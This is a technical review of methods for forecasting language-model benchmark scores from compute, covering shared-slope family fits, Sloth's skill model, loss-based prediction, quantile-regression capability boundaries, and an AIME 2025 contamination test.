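Ruan and colleagues' equations give every family its own slope and constant, and a single model is not enough to estimate both. A forecaster needs less data if families share some of these numbers. In the simplest version, all families share one slope and each has its own constant. The forecaster can then estimate a new family's constant from one small model and use the shared slope to extend the family's line to larger models. The arithmetic is the same as for developer fixed effects, but the aim is to forecast the performance of models that do not exist yet.

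In the earlier example of the invented families A and B, A's three models give a slope of 0.5. Now imagine that B's developer has trained only its smallest model, which used 10^23 FLOP and has log-odds of 0. With A's slope, the forecast for a B model trained with 10^25 FLOP is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, or a score of 73%. The forecast is correct because B's slope is also 0.5. Using A's constant as well would have given log-odds of 0, or 50%, because that constant doesn't account for B's better recipe.

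The forecast fails if B's slope differs from A's.

| B's real slope | Forecast at 10^25 FLOP | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 83% |

A forecaster can't detect a wrong slope from B's small model, because all three lines pass through it. In log-odds, the forecast error is the difference between the slopes times the number of factors of ten in compute between the small model and the large one. Real slopes can differ enough to matter. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, the slope was 0.46 for Llama 2 and 0.28 for Llama 3.1. A forecast of Llama 3.1 405B from the 8B model, across a fiftyfold increase in compute, would have been too high by 0.18 × 1.7, or about 0.3, if it had used the Llama 2 slope. That is nearly a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

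With a second small model, B's developer could estimate B's own slope, but the estimate would often be poor. Suppose the second model used 10^23.2 FLOP, so its log-odds should be 0.1, but by luck it scores 2.5 points too high and gets 0.2. The two models then imply a slope of 1.0, and the forecast for 10^25 FLOP jumps to 88%. Keeping the shared slope and averaging over both models gives 74%. A shared slope that is somewhat wrong can therefore be safer than a family's own slope estimated over a narrow range of compute.

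### Sloth

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, extend this idea to many benchmarks at once. Like Ruan and colleagues, they assume that a few underlying abilities, which they call skills, determine all the benchmark scores. They predict each skill from the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D):

S = α_f + β₁ · log N + β₂ · log D + β₃ · log N · log D

logit(y) = λ · S + b

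S is the level of a skill, and α_f is the starting level of family f, which includes the effects of data quality, post-training and everything else its models have in common. Each skill has its own three β's, which are the same for every family. In the second equation, y is the corrected benchmark score, λ is the benchmark's set of weights on the skills, and b is a constant for the benchmark.

If β₁ equals β₂ and β₃ is zero, only the product of N and D matters, and the first equation becomes a line against compute. Otherwise, a large model trained on little text and a small model trained on a lot of text can have different skills at the same compute. Because of the last term, raising log N by one adds β₁ + β₃ · log D to the skill, so families trained on different amounts of text can have slightly different slopes even though they share all the β's. Maia Polo and colleagues included this term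 partly because Pythia models, which saw relatively little text, hardly improve with size on two hard benchmarks, while Qwen2 models improve a lot. Pythia's scores may also be flat simply because they are close to chance.

Sharing skills between benchmarks reduces the number of constants to fit. A method that gives each family a separate constant on each of 12 benchmarks needs 12 new numbers for every new family, while Sloth with three skills needs only three. Sloth can estimate these from all 12 scores of the family's small model, so a lucky result on one benchmark distorts the estimates less. By the team's count, Sloth fits 159 numbers for 30 families instead of 396.

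Sloth has two versions. The basic one uses the logistic curve and a fixed chance level. The full one trains a small neural network to find the shape of each benchmark's curve, under the constraint that scores never fall as skills rise.

### Forecasting the larger models of a family

The team extended Ruan and colleagues' collection to 30 families with scores on two public leaderboards of six benchmarks each. They held out all but the smallest model of one family at a time and predicted the scores of that family's other models. They counted base models and their instruction-tuned versions as separate families, and when testing one, they left the other out of the fit.

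The table shows the average errors, in percentage points, for one test family, Yi-1.5, on the first leaderboard. This family has models with 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text. The methods with components or skills use two components or two skills.

| Method | Only the 6B model known | 6B and 9B models known |
|---|---|---|
| One compute curve for all families | 11.0 | – |
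| Compute, with a constant for each family | 2.3 | 6.5 (own slope too) |
| Principal components predicted from compute | 3.5 | 9.0 (own slope too) |
| Parameters and tokens, no shared skills | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Sloth, basic | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Sloth, full | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Giving the family its own starting point cuts the error from 11.0 to 2.3 points, which is nearly all the improvement. Shared skills add almost nothing to accuracy for this family. Maia Polo and colleagues report that, across all the test families, Sloth's errors were similar to or lower than those of the method that uses parameters and tokens but no skills, and that Sloth often beat the methods based on compute.

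When the two compute-based methods also estimated a separate slope for Yi-1.5, their errors more than doubled. The columns are not quite comparable, since the second covers only the 34B model, which is the hardest to predict. But the methods that kept shared slopes did about as well as before or slightly worse. The 9B model used 1.5 times the compute of the 6B model, and the 34B model used 3.8 times that of the 9B. A line through the two small models therefore has to extend past the 9B model by more than three times the distance between them, which magnifies any error in their scores.

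Yi-1.5 was one of the easier families to predict. Whatever the number of skills, the full version had an error of about ten points or more for at least one family on the same leaderboard. Versions of Sloth without family constants could match the others on some benchmarks, but their predictions for Yi-1.5 were off by 6 to 11 points. The method therefore usually needs at least one finished model from the new family. The team also warns that the learned curves may not hold for a model very different from those in the data.

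The test also let the fit use newer model families to predict older ones. For example, it could use Llama 3 and Qwen2, from 2024, to predict OPT, from 2022. A real forecaster would have data only from older families, so the errors would be larger than in this test if slopes change as training recipes improve.

Because Sloth predicts skills from N and D, it can forecast a model's score on a new task before anyone trains the model, which Ruan and colleagues' method cannot do. Maia Polo's team predicted Llama 3 70B's programming scores this way and described the accuracy as decent. When they calculated skills from the finished model's own scores, Sloth and principal components had similar errors. For AgentBench, they had to drop the family constants to avoid overfitting.

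They also forecast how much models gain from repeated attempts at a problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 5% chance of success on one attempt becomes about 40% over ten. They predicted p for every problem in a set from MATH, applied this formula to each, and averaged the results. The forecasts for the largest Llama 3 Instruct, Gemma and Pythia models were close to the real curves, although the equation for each problem was based on only seven smaller models.

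### What the shared slopes can mean

The team fitted three skills and named them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, after the benchmarks with the largest weights. Knowledge rose most with more parameters and text, while the other two depended more on the family. The names are only approximate. When the team fitted two skills, instruction following got mixed with other skills. When it fitted four, the finding that instruction following depends on both parameters and text did not hold up.

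The team then used the slopes to calculate how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute. The table shows the recommended split for 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Skill to maximize | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 31 billion | 0.18 trillion | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0.37 billion | 15 trillion | 41,000 |
| Instruction following | 0.72 billion | 7.8 trillion | 11,000 |

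The advice stops at 0.18 trillion tokens for reasoning and 15 trillion for knowledge because the team limited the calculation to the range of its data. A developer who followed the advice for reasoning would train a model much like Meta's OPT models. OPT-66B scored less than half as much as Qwen1.5-4B on MMLU, which has a large weight on the reasoning skill, although Qwen1.5-4B used slightly less compute. Sloth's family constants can account for this difference, but the fit then has to separate the effect of more text from the effect of a better recipe.

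The effect of text is hard to estimate separately with these data. Within a family that uses one token count for all sizes, as Llama 2 and many others do, β₂ · log D is the same for every model, so it merges with the constant α_f. We can distinguish the two only in families whose models were trained on different amounts of text. The constants keep differences between families from biasing the slope for size, much as separate constants did for A and B, but they leave little evidence about the effect of text. That matters more for deciding how much text to train on than for forecasting a 34B model trained on the same text as its smaller relatives.

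### Borrowing parameters to predict loss

Researchers have also tried using data from one model family to help predict another's loss, which is smoother than benchmark scores. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) collected losses from 485 models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. It used Hoffmann and colleagues' equation, which has a floor, a term for parameters and a term for tokens.

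Fitting each family separately gave widely different values for all the constants. But the two constants in the parameter term tended to rise and fall together, as did the two in the token term. A larger multiplier with a larger exponent can give nearly the same loss over the relevant range, so families can behave more alike than their constants suggest.

Choshen and colleagues used this to predict a large model's loss from a single smaller model. The number of parameters never changes during a training run, so the parameter term can't be separated from the floor using data from one run. They therefore took the parameter term from an earlier study and fitted the rest to losses measured at many points during the smaller model's training. For OLMo, the prediction for the 7B model based on the 1B model was within 1% of the actual loss. For OPT, predictions for the 175B model were off by 25%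 when based on the 13B model and by 15% when based on the 30B model. The T5-Pile family, which has a different architecture from most of the others, did not fit the pattern at all.

An error of 25% is very large for loss. Assuming that the large model will be no better than the best small one requires no fitting and gives an average error of 18% across the families. Choshen's team regards an error of about 4% as the best to expect, because repeating a training run with a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%. This variation is a particular problem when a forecast depends on one small model, since an unlucky run shifts the whole line. The team recommends training about five models of different sizes if possible.

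An accurate prediction of loss may still be too rough to predict a benchmark score. The equation of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a model trained on 2 trillion tokens a loss of 2.02 with 7 billion parameters and 1.92 with 70 billion. The difference is only 5%, because most of the loss is the floor. Yet Llama 2 70B scores about 26 points higher on MMLU than Llama 2 7B. An error of 4% in the predicted loss would be nearly as large as the difference in loss between the two models.

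Two models with the same loss can also get different benchmark scores because one was trained on the test's format. Choshen and colleagues included benchmark results in their collection, but they tested borrowing only for predicting loss.

### The base model as a common cause

Tuning after the main training stage can change some benchmark scores a lot without changing a model's place on the compute axis. Jin and colleagues tuned four base models on instruction data for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as using a word a set number of times. They put the dataset's size at roughly 500 examples. The table shows scores before and after tuning, in percent.

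| Base model | IFEval | BIG-Bench Hard | Hardest MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12 → 50 | 46 → 49 | 5 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 54 → 55 | 23 → 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 61 → 63 | 29 → 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 → 63 | 53 → 52 | 13 → 12 |

The experiment was a check on a larger analysis of more than 1,500 models from a public leaderboard, nearly all of them tuned versions of a few base models. The team wanted to know whether improving one capability also improves another. A simple correlation across the leaderboard cannot show this, because a good base model raises every score of all its versions. To control for this confounder, the team compared versions of the same base model.

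Even within one base model, a correlation between instruction following and mathematics does not show which affects the other. The team infers the direction from differences between base models. Suppose that mathematical ability M depends on instruction following I through M = w · I + m, where m varies independently of I, and that w is 0.3 for one base model and 0.6 for another. Independent component analysis, a statistical method, can split the scores into two independent components. One is I for both base models. The other is m, which equals M − 0.3 · I for one base model and M − 0.6 · I for the other. The component whose formula stays the same belongs to the cause, so instruction following affects mathematics. If w were 0.3 for both, neither formula would change, and the team could not determine the direction from the data.

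This reasoning depends on several assumptions:

1. Benchmark scores are weighted sums of a few capabilities, with the same weights for every base model.
2. Among the versions of one base model, the capabilities affect each other linearly and without loops. The order is the same for every base model, but the strength of the effects differs.
3. Each capability has its own source of variation, independent of the others.
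4. These sources do not follow a bell curve, because independent component analysis cannot separate them if they do.

The third assumption is the easiest to doubt. A team that tunes a model on both instructions and mathematics problems improves both capabilities without either causing the other. Jin and colleagues allow for some dependence between the sources and measure it on a scale where 0 means none. They got a low value, 0.04, but only after dropping Qwen2-7B from the five base models with similar score patterns, which left Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

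The resulting order is general reasoning, then instruction following, then advanced mathematics. The names are again approximate, since the instruction-following factor has a weight of 0.93 on IFEval but also 0.77 on the hardest MATH problems.

The tuning experiment only partly supports this order. The estimated effect of instruction following on mathematics is 0.27 for Llama 3 8B, 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-14B. Multiplying these by the gains on IFEval and its weight of 0.93 gives an expected gain of about nine points in mathematics for each model. The actual gains were 0, 5 and 3 points, so the Qwen models improved, but by less than the estimates imply. As the team points out, better formatting of answers could explain such gains without any improvement in mathematical reasoning.

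Jin and colleagues also repeated the analysis with two more base models. The link from instruction following to mathematics remained, but the link from general reasoning to instruction following was less stable because the first factor became a trade-off between the two. They also mention selection as a concern, since people upload many tuned Qwen models, probably because tuning improves them so visibly.

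The causal order provides no evidence about training compute, because all versions of a base model share the compute of its main training stage. Comparing these versions removes every difference in that compute, along with the differences in recipe. An ordinary regression with a constant for each base model would also remove both.

The team concludes that compute in the main training stage largely determines general capability. It bases this on a separate curve, fitted across base models, that relates BIG-Bench Hard scores to compute and adjusts for tuning. The curve's R² is 0.57, and tuned models score 1.7 points lower on average. The small effect of tuning suggests that general capability is mostly settled by the end of the main stage, but that stage includes the choice of data and architecture as well as the amount of compute. Because the curve has no constants for family or date, it cannot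 separate the effects of data, architecture and compute.

The team recommends that developers with enough money scale up the main training stage, because gains in general reasoning should carry over to more specialized abilities. This advice relies on both the compute curve, which does not adjust for training recipe, and the link from reasoning to instruction following, which weakened when the team added two base models.

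## The best score attained at a given amount of compute

Zhang and colleagues, who also ran the tuning experiment, used public leaderboard data to estimate how high the best post-trained models score at each level of training compute. They call this score the capability boundary. Their study, mentioned in the first section, covers about 7,000 models.

Anyone can tune an open model and submit it to a leaderboard, so many of the entries are poor. These lower a line fitted through the middle of the points, even though a failed attempt at post-training is weak evidence of what a careful one could achieve. Ecologists have a similar problem when they study how food limits the number of fish in a stream, because a stream with plenty of food can still have few fish for reasons nobody measured. Cade, Terrell and Schroeder (1999), in *Estimating effects of limiting factors with regression quantiles*,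 therefore looked at the upper edge of such data. In both of their examples, the limiting factor had a larger effect on the upper edge than on the average.

### Fitting a percentile instead of an average

The standard method for fitting an upper edge is quantile regression, which Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, introduced. Ordinary regression treats a point above the line and a point equally far below it in the same way. Quantile regression penalizes them differently. For a percentile τ, written as a number between 0 and 1, the penalty for a score y when the curve is at height q is

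τ · (y − q) if the score is above the curve

(1 − τ) · (q − y) if the score is below it

Suppose five models with the same training compute score 30, 35, 40, 50 and 70, and τ is 0.75. The fit then penalizes a model above the line by 0.75 for each point of distance, and a model below it by 0.25.

| Height of the line | Total distance to models below | Total distance to models above | Total penalty |
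|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (the median) | 15 | 40 | 33.75 |
| 45 (the average) | 30 | 30 | 30.00 |
| 50 | 45 | 20 | 26.25 |
| 70 (the best score) | 125 | 0 | 31.25 |

The penalty is smallest at 50, the lowest of the five scores with at least 75% of the models at or below it. If τ is 0.5, models above and below count equally and the result is the median, which Koenker and Hallock call the central special case in *Quantile Regression* (2001). The same penalty can be used to fit a curve whose height changes with compute. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 0.98, so a model above their curve counts 49 times as much as one equally far below.

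The team decided against using the best score at each level of compute, partly because it tends to rise with the number of models tested. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 models is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 100 is 2.5, while the 98th percentile stays at about 2.1. The best score can also be a fluke. One tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on the hardest MATH problems. The next-best versions of the same base model reached only 36% and 8%. The team suspects that isolated results like this can come from leaked questions or tuning to the benchmark, but they did not investigate this one.

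A percentile protects against flukes only if there are enough models. With fewer than 50 models at one level of compute, the height with the lowest penalty at τ = 0.98 is the best score. The boundary is less sensitive to flukes than the best score at each level, because a single smooth curve has to fit all levels of compute.

### The boundaries on six benchmarks

For each benchmark, the team fitted the curve

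q(C) = y₀ + L · σ(a + β · log C)

where σ is the logistic function, y₀ is the floor, L is the total rise from floor to ceiling, and β is at least zero. The curve can therefore level off below 100%, and it can never fall as compute grows. C is the compute used to train the base model, without any post-training.

The table shows the estimates for 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 2 70B. The figures for the median model come from an unsigned reanalysis of the team's released data. One part, titled *At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated 0.98-quantile boundary reaches 0.539 accuracy*, reproduces the team's figures and repeats the fit with τ = 0.5.

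| Benchmark | Median model | Boundary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 54% | 83% | 29 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 55% | 70% | 15 |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 56% | 15 |
| MATH, hardest problems | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| MuSR | 42% | 53% | 11 |
| GPQA | 31% | 42% | 11 |

The difference between a typical model and a very good one is largest for instruction following and mathematics. The scores are raw, so they include lucky guesses. GPQA's questions have four options, and correcting for chance lowers its boundary from 42% to 23%.

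The estimates also rest on fewer models than the study's totals suggest. Of the 4,576 leaderboard entries in the released data, only 3,663 have the parameter and token counts needed to calculate 6ND; the other 913 do not. The fit also excludes the newly tested models. The team found that testing a well-chosen selection of models, with about 20% of the full evaluation budget, gives nearly the same curves. For GPQA and MuSR, 5% was enough.

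Zhang and colleagues also compared the boundary with the scores of official base models. Base models are close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on IFEval and the hardest MATH problems. They also often score lower than other base models trained with less compute, while the upper edge of the post-trained scores rises much more steadily. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential after post-training more reliably than its score as a base model.

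Part of this contrast comes from the method of comparison. The fitted boundary cannot fall as compute increases, and even without a fitted curve, a percentile of many scores varies less than the scores of single models. Base models would therefore look more erratic than the boundary even if post-training had no effect.

The team also fitted boundaries to principal components of the six benchmarks, similar to those of Ruan and colleagues. Only the first component's boundary clearly rises with compute, and those for the second and third are almost flat.

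### Whether the boundary holds for later models

A developer planning a new model needs a boundary that will still be accurate when the model is finished. To test whether a boundary stays accurate, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first running up to June 2024 and the others covering each of the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next, using only the range of compute that both periods covered.

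If the boundary is right, 98% of the later models should score at or below it. The coverage error is the actual percentage minus 98, so it is negative when more than 2% of those models score above the boundary. The reanalysis gives the figures for each period in *Unlike the stable boundaries for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, and MUSR*.

| Benchmark | Period 1 → 2 | Period 2 → 3 | Period 3 → 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
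| BIG-Bench Hard | +1.4 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| GPQA | +2.0 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| MuSR | +1.6 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.5 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| IFEval | −6.7 | −0.8 | +1.9 |
| MATH, hardest problems | −5.0 | −1.2 | −3.1 |

The mathematics boundary rose in every period. Overall, 4.8% of later models exceeded the earlier curve instead of the intended 2%. In the reanalysis, assigning models to periods at random nearly eliminated the error on MATH, so the excess is connected with time. It could reflect better post-training, but leaked questions or a changing mix of base models would produce the same pattern. The boundary for IFEval rose sharply once and then stopped rising.

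On the other four benchmarks, the error is never more than two points, and the team calls these boundaries stable. But a positive error cannot be more than two points, because coverage cannot exceed 100%. The +2.0 for GPQA means that no model from the second period scored above the first period's curve. The test shows that these boundaries did not rise noticeably from one quarter to the next, but it would not detect a curve that was much too high.

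The curves seem somewhat high. Even in the period used for fitting, between 98.6% and 99.9% of models are at or below them, depending on the benchmark. One likely reason is that the team rounded off the corner in the penalty to make the penalty easier to minimize, so models just below the curve still push it up a little. According to the reanalysis's *Executive summary*, a sharper corner changes at least one of the six estimates for 10^24 FLOP by 3.3 percentage points.

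#### What compute adds to the prediction

The team compared their S-curve with a horizontal line, which predicts the same boundary for every model whatever its compute. On later models, the average size of the coverage error was 2.2 points for the S-curve and 3.6 for the horizontal line. Coverage error is a poor way to judge how much compute helps, so this surprisingly small gap is weak evidence that compute helps little. A line at a score of 100% would have every model below it and an error of exactly 2.0 points at every level of compute, so it would beat the S-curve while predicting nothing.

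The quantile-regression penalty is a better measure because it also counts how far the curve is above the models below it. With scores written as numbers between 0 and 1, the average penalty on later models was 0.0049 for the S-curve and 0.0062 for the horizontal line, so taking compute into account reduces the penalty by about a fifth. For comparison, if the average score were 40%, a line at 100% would get a penalty of 0.012. The size of the reduction also depends on how the errors are averaged. According to *Post-training capability boundaries are modeled as sigmoid functions of log10(FLOPs)*, another part of the reanalysis, the published figures give each combination of benchmark and period equal weight, and weighting by the number of models would change them materially.

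#### Newer model families

Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues then used the same procedure to test about 2,400 open models that were released between April 2024 and March 2026 and were not on the leaderboard. They published the results as a dataset called PROTEUS-2K. On five benchmarks, nearly all the best new scores were below the old boundary. On the hardest MATH problems, several models from new families scored well above it, mainly at the high end of the compute range.

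This is a harder test than looking one quarter ahead, though most of the models were not built on new base models. The paper breaks down 1,346 of them by base model. The largest groups are versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which were already on the leaderboard, and only 171 models are versions of the new base models listed in the breakdown (Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3 1B and SmolLM3-3B).

Another of the team's fits, which relates the boundary to parameters and release date and includes the newer models, shows how far the mathematics boundary moved. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it puts the boundary on the hardest MATH problems at 3% at the start of the data and 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, the boundary rises only from 15% to 52%. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP, so the estimate of 54% for MATH at that compute was probably far out of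 date by 2026. The same fit implies, implausibly, that size made no difference on MMLU-Pro at the start of the data, so these figures are rough.

The relationship with compute is also less consistent among leading closed models. On GPQA Diamond, scores clearly rise with compute, and the S-curve fits about as well as a more flexible curve. But on the hardest MATH problems and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, the team did not find that scores rose with compute.

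### The AIME 2025 contamination check

Mathematics scores might be rising because models have seen the questions. The real AIME 2025 took place in early February 2025, so models released earlier could hardly have trained on it. Zhang and colleagues compared AIME scores before and after February 6 using the equation

logit(AIME 2025) = α + β · logit(MATH-500) + γ · (1 if released after the competition, otherwise 0)

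MATH-500 is older than all the models, so leaked MATH-500 questions could have helped any of them. If AIME questions leaked, only the later models should do better on AIME than expected from their MATH-500 scores, which would make γ positive.

With 90 models, the team found a positive γ that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and they say that modest contamination remains possible. The reanalysis in *A cross-benchmark shift test applied to AIME-2025 scores* estimates γ at 0.58, with a standard error of 0.33, from 28 earlier and 62 later models. A shift of 0.58 in log-odds would raise a model's score from 50% to 64%. A shift of 1.11, the upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval, would raise it to 75%. The result therefore excludes only very large average inflation, and the best single estimate is substantial.

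The p-value also depends on the test. The published value comes from shuffling the before-and-after labels among models with similar MATH-500 scores, which guards against mistaking a curved relationship between the two benchmarks for contamination. An ordinary one-sided test with the same estimate and standard error would give about 0.04.

To check whether the method can detect contamination, the reanalysis added 0.8 to the log-odds of every later model's AIME score. The test then gave p = 0.0005. But there was already a shift of 0.58, so this result shows that the test can detect a total shift of about 1.4, and leaves open whether it can detect one of 0.8.

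A clearly positive γ would not have proved contamination either. Reasoning models became common at about the same time, and they may really have improved more on AIME than on MATH-500.

### What the boundary depends on

Zhang and colleagues describe their curve as an "empirical attainable boundary for the observed model population". That population depends on which base models people chose to tune. By the paper's count, 633 leaderboard entries are versions of Llama 3 8B and fewer than 50 are versions of Llama 2 70B, although the two base models took similar amounts of compute to train. The boundary at that amount of compute therefore mostly reflects what people did with Llama 3 8B, and it is unknown what 600 attempts with a less popular base model would have achieved.

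A percentile depends less on the number of attempts than the maximum does, but it still depends on the mix of models. Suppose, for example, that two base models have the same training compute. Tuned versions of the better one average 50% and tuned versions of the weaker one average 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each group.

| Share of versions built on the better base model | 98th percentile of all versions |
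|---|---|
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 90% | 60% |

The boundary rises nine points as people switch to the better base model, even though neither base model has changed and nobody has become better at tuning.

The best scores also depend on how much effort went into raising them. If everyone tunes for instruction following and hardly anyone for MuSR, the MuSR boundary may be low and stable for that reason alone. The data also exclude unpublished post-training methods, so the curve is not an upper limit on the score achievable with a given amount of compute.

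The boundary may be too optimistic for an ordinary developer. By definition, only about 2% of the models in the population exceed it, although Zhang and colleagues, in a summary for general readers, call it the best performance "reliably achievable" with a given compute budget. A developer whose attempts were independent and no better than everyone else's would need 114 of them for a 90% chance of exceeding the boundary at least once. A skilled team would need fewer, but the curve doesn't show how many.

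The boundary is also a poor guide to how much one developer would gain from more compute. Meta trained Llama 2 70B with nearly 10^24 FLOP, and its raw MMLU-Pro score is about 37%. The boundary at 10^24 FLOP is 56%, so the difference comes mostly from newer training recipes.

The slope of the boundary, like the slope of a line through the middle, mixes the effect of compute with the effect of the recipe. In the earlier example of families A and B, the best models at the five levels of compute have log-odds of −2, −1.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A straight line fitted to them has a slope of 0.8, the same as the pooled slope, although ten times more compute adds only 0.5 with either recipe. The line is steeper because the best models with little compute use the old recipe and the best models with a lot of compute use the new one.

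## What experiments with compute under control add

All of these fits combine the effects of compute and the training recipe, because developers choose the two together. A researcher who trains models from scratch can vary one while holding the other fixed. These experiments use less compute than the models at the right-hand end of the plot, but they show which relationships between compute and scores are stable and which depend on factors the plot leaves out.

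### Tokens per parameter

Two models with the same training compute can have very different numbers of tokens per parameter. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, measured how much this matters. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three text collections and varied M, the number of tokens per parameter, from 5 to 640.

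For each value of M, the part of the loss above its floor fell as a power of compute. Changing M moved the line up or down on a chart with two logarithmic axes, but hardly changed its slope. This follows from the equation of Hoffmann and colleagues if the parameter term and the token term have the same exponent:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^α

With C = 6ND and M = D/N, the number of parameters is N = √(C/(6M)) and the number of tokens is D = √(CM/6). Substituting these gives

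L = E + (a · M^(α/2) + b · M^(−α/2)) / C^(α/2)

where a and b are A and B multiplied by a constant. The exponent of C doesn't contain M. The bracket contains nothing else that varies, so M only sets the height of the line. The bracket is smallest at one best ratio and grows in both directions from there.

Gadre and colleagues fitted this equation to five small models, only one of which had an unusually high ratio (320 tokens per parameter). The fitted equation accurately predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute as the five together. They had tuned settings such as batch size only at 20 tokens per parameter, so some of the extra loss at high ratios may come from poorly suited settings.

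The ratio of training tokens to parameters might seem to explain why Gemma-2B and OPT-66B score so differently on MMLU with nearly the same compute. The table gives the predicted loss of both models, and of a hypothetical model with the same compute and 20 tokens per parameter, based on the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
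| OPT-66B | 2.7 | 2.06 | 27.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 3,000 | 2.08 | 41.8% |
| Imaginary model | 20 | 2.03 | – |

Both real models are some way from the best ratio, on opposite sides of it, and their predicted losses are almost equal. If anything OPT-66B should be slightly ahead. Gemma-2B's lead of 15 points therefore has to come from something else, such as better data or more practice with the test. (Gemma-2B's ratio is far outside the range that Hoffmann's group tested, so the second decimal is not worth much.)

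The ratio of training tokens to parameters can also affect the slope within a family. In Llama 3.1, it falls from about 1,900 for the 8B model to about 37 for the 405B model. By the same equation, this fiftyfold increase in compute cuts the loss above the floor by 50%. With the ratio held constant, it would have cut the loss by 47%. So the within-family slope is slightly too steep for a developer who plans to scale up both parameters and training text, but this error is much smaller than the differences between recipes.

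### Replacing compute with loss

If two models with equal compute can have different losses, loss might be the better horizontal axis. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on twelve benchmarks.

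When scores were plotted against loss, the copies of all three models fell on the same curve, with no visible difference between model sizes at a given loss. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996. It was weaker on MMLU (−0.804), because scores there did not rise above chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. GSM8K and two Chinese benchmarks had nearly the same threshold.

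A copy saved halfway through a run differs slightly from a finished model because the learning rate is still high. Du and colleagues therefore also trained 28 smaller models to completion, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. Their results also largely fell on shared curves, although these models were too weak to beat chance on the four benchmarks with a threshold.

With a fixed recipe, how a model reached its loss hardly affects its benchmark score. A large model that stopped training early and a small one that trained for longer get about the same score if they predict text equally well. Compute affects the score through the loss, so once the loss is known, the number of tokens per parameter adds little to a prediction of the score.

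The result is harder to apply across developers, because loss is an average per token and tokenizers cut text into pieces of different lengths. If two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a negative logarithm of 50, but one tokenizer cuts it into 25 tokens and the other into 20, the losses are 2.0 and 2.5. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes this difference, but the loss still depends on the passage. A model trained mostly on code will have a low loss on code and a high one on novels, so which of two models has the lower loss can depend on the text the tester picks.

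Du and colleagues also examined one family from another developer, the original LLaMA models, using losses and scores they read off Meta's charts. Most of the points again followed a common trend, except during the first tenth of the 65B model's training, when it scored below smaller models with the same loss. They suspect that Meta smoothed the curves. The LLaMA models are compared only with each other, because the text and tokenizer differ from those in the main experiment.

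Loss also has limits as a predictor of performance on specific tasks. Gadre and colleagues used loss to predict their 6.9B model's average error on 17 benchmarks to within one percentage point, using runs with a twentieth of the compute, but they found individual benchmarks hard to predict. They also chose the 17 from a set of 46 partly because small models already scored at least ten points above chance on them, which excludes tasks where scores jump only in larger models.

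### Runs at matched compute

For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), Held, Hall and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, at fixed compute budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP. CommonPile contains only openly licensed text, DCLM is filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC adds machine-written rephrasings to web text. Like Hoffmann's group, they trained several model sizes at each budget and looked for the one with the lowest loss. They used a fixed rule to adjust settings such as the learning rate to the model's width and budget.

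Their question was whether more compute closes the gap between two kinds of test material. If the loss on each falls as a power of compute, the ratio of the two losses is also a power of compute:

ratio = γ · C^Δβ

γ is the initial disparity, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. The gap narrows if Δβ is negative and widens if it is positive.

On MMLU the gaps between subjects narrowed. For models trained on Nemotron-CC, the loss on science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 between the smallest and largest compute budgets, while the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore reduced the loss by about 20% on science and mathematics and about 29% on humanities. The models and training recipe were the same for both groups of questions, so the effect of ten times more compute on MMLU depends on which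 questions the exam includes.

The team also compared loss on written English from different countries with loss on American English. As compute grew, the gap narrowed slightly for Canadian English, stayed about the same for English from Singapore, and widened for English from Nigeria and Sri Lanka. Loss tended to improve faster for countries with more English speakers online when the samples were collected, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten regional collections. That suggests the amount of similar text in the training data affects the slope of the line as well as its height. If so, a developer who adds more test-like material may change how quickly its scores rise with compute, and a constant for each developer can't correct for that.

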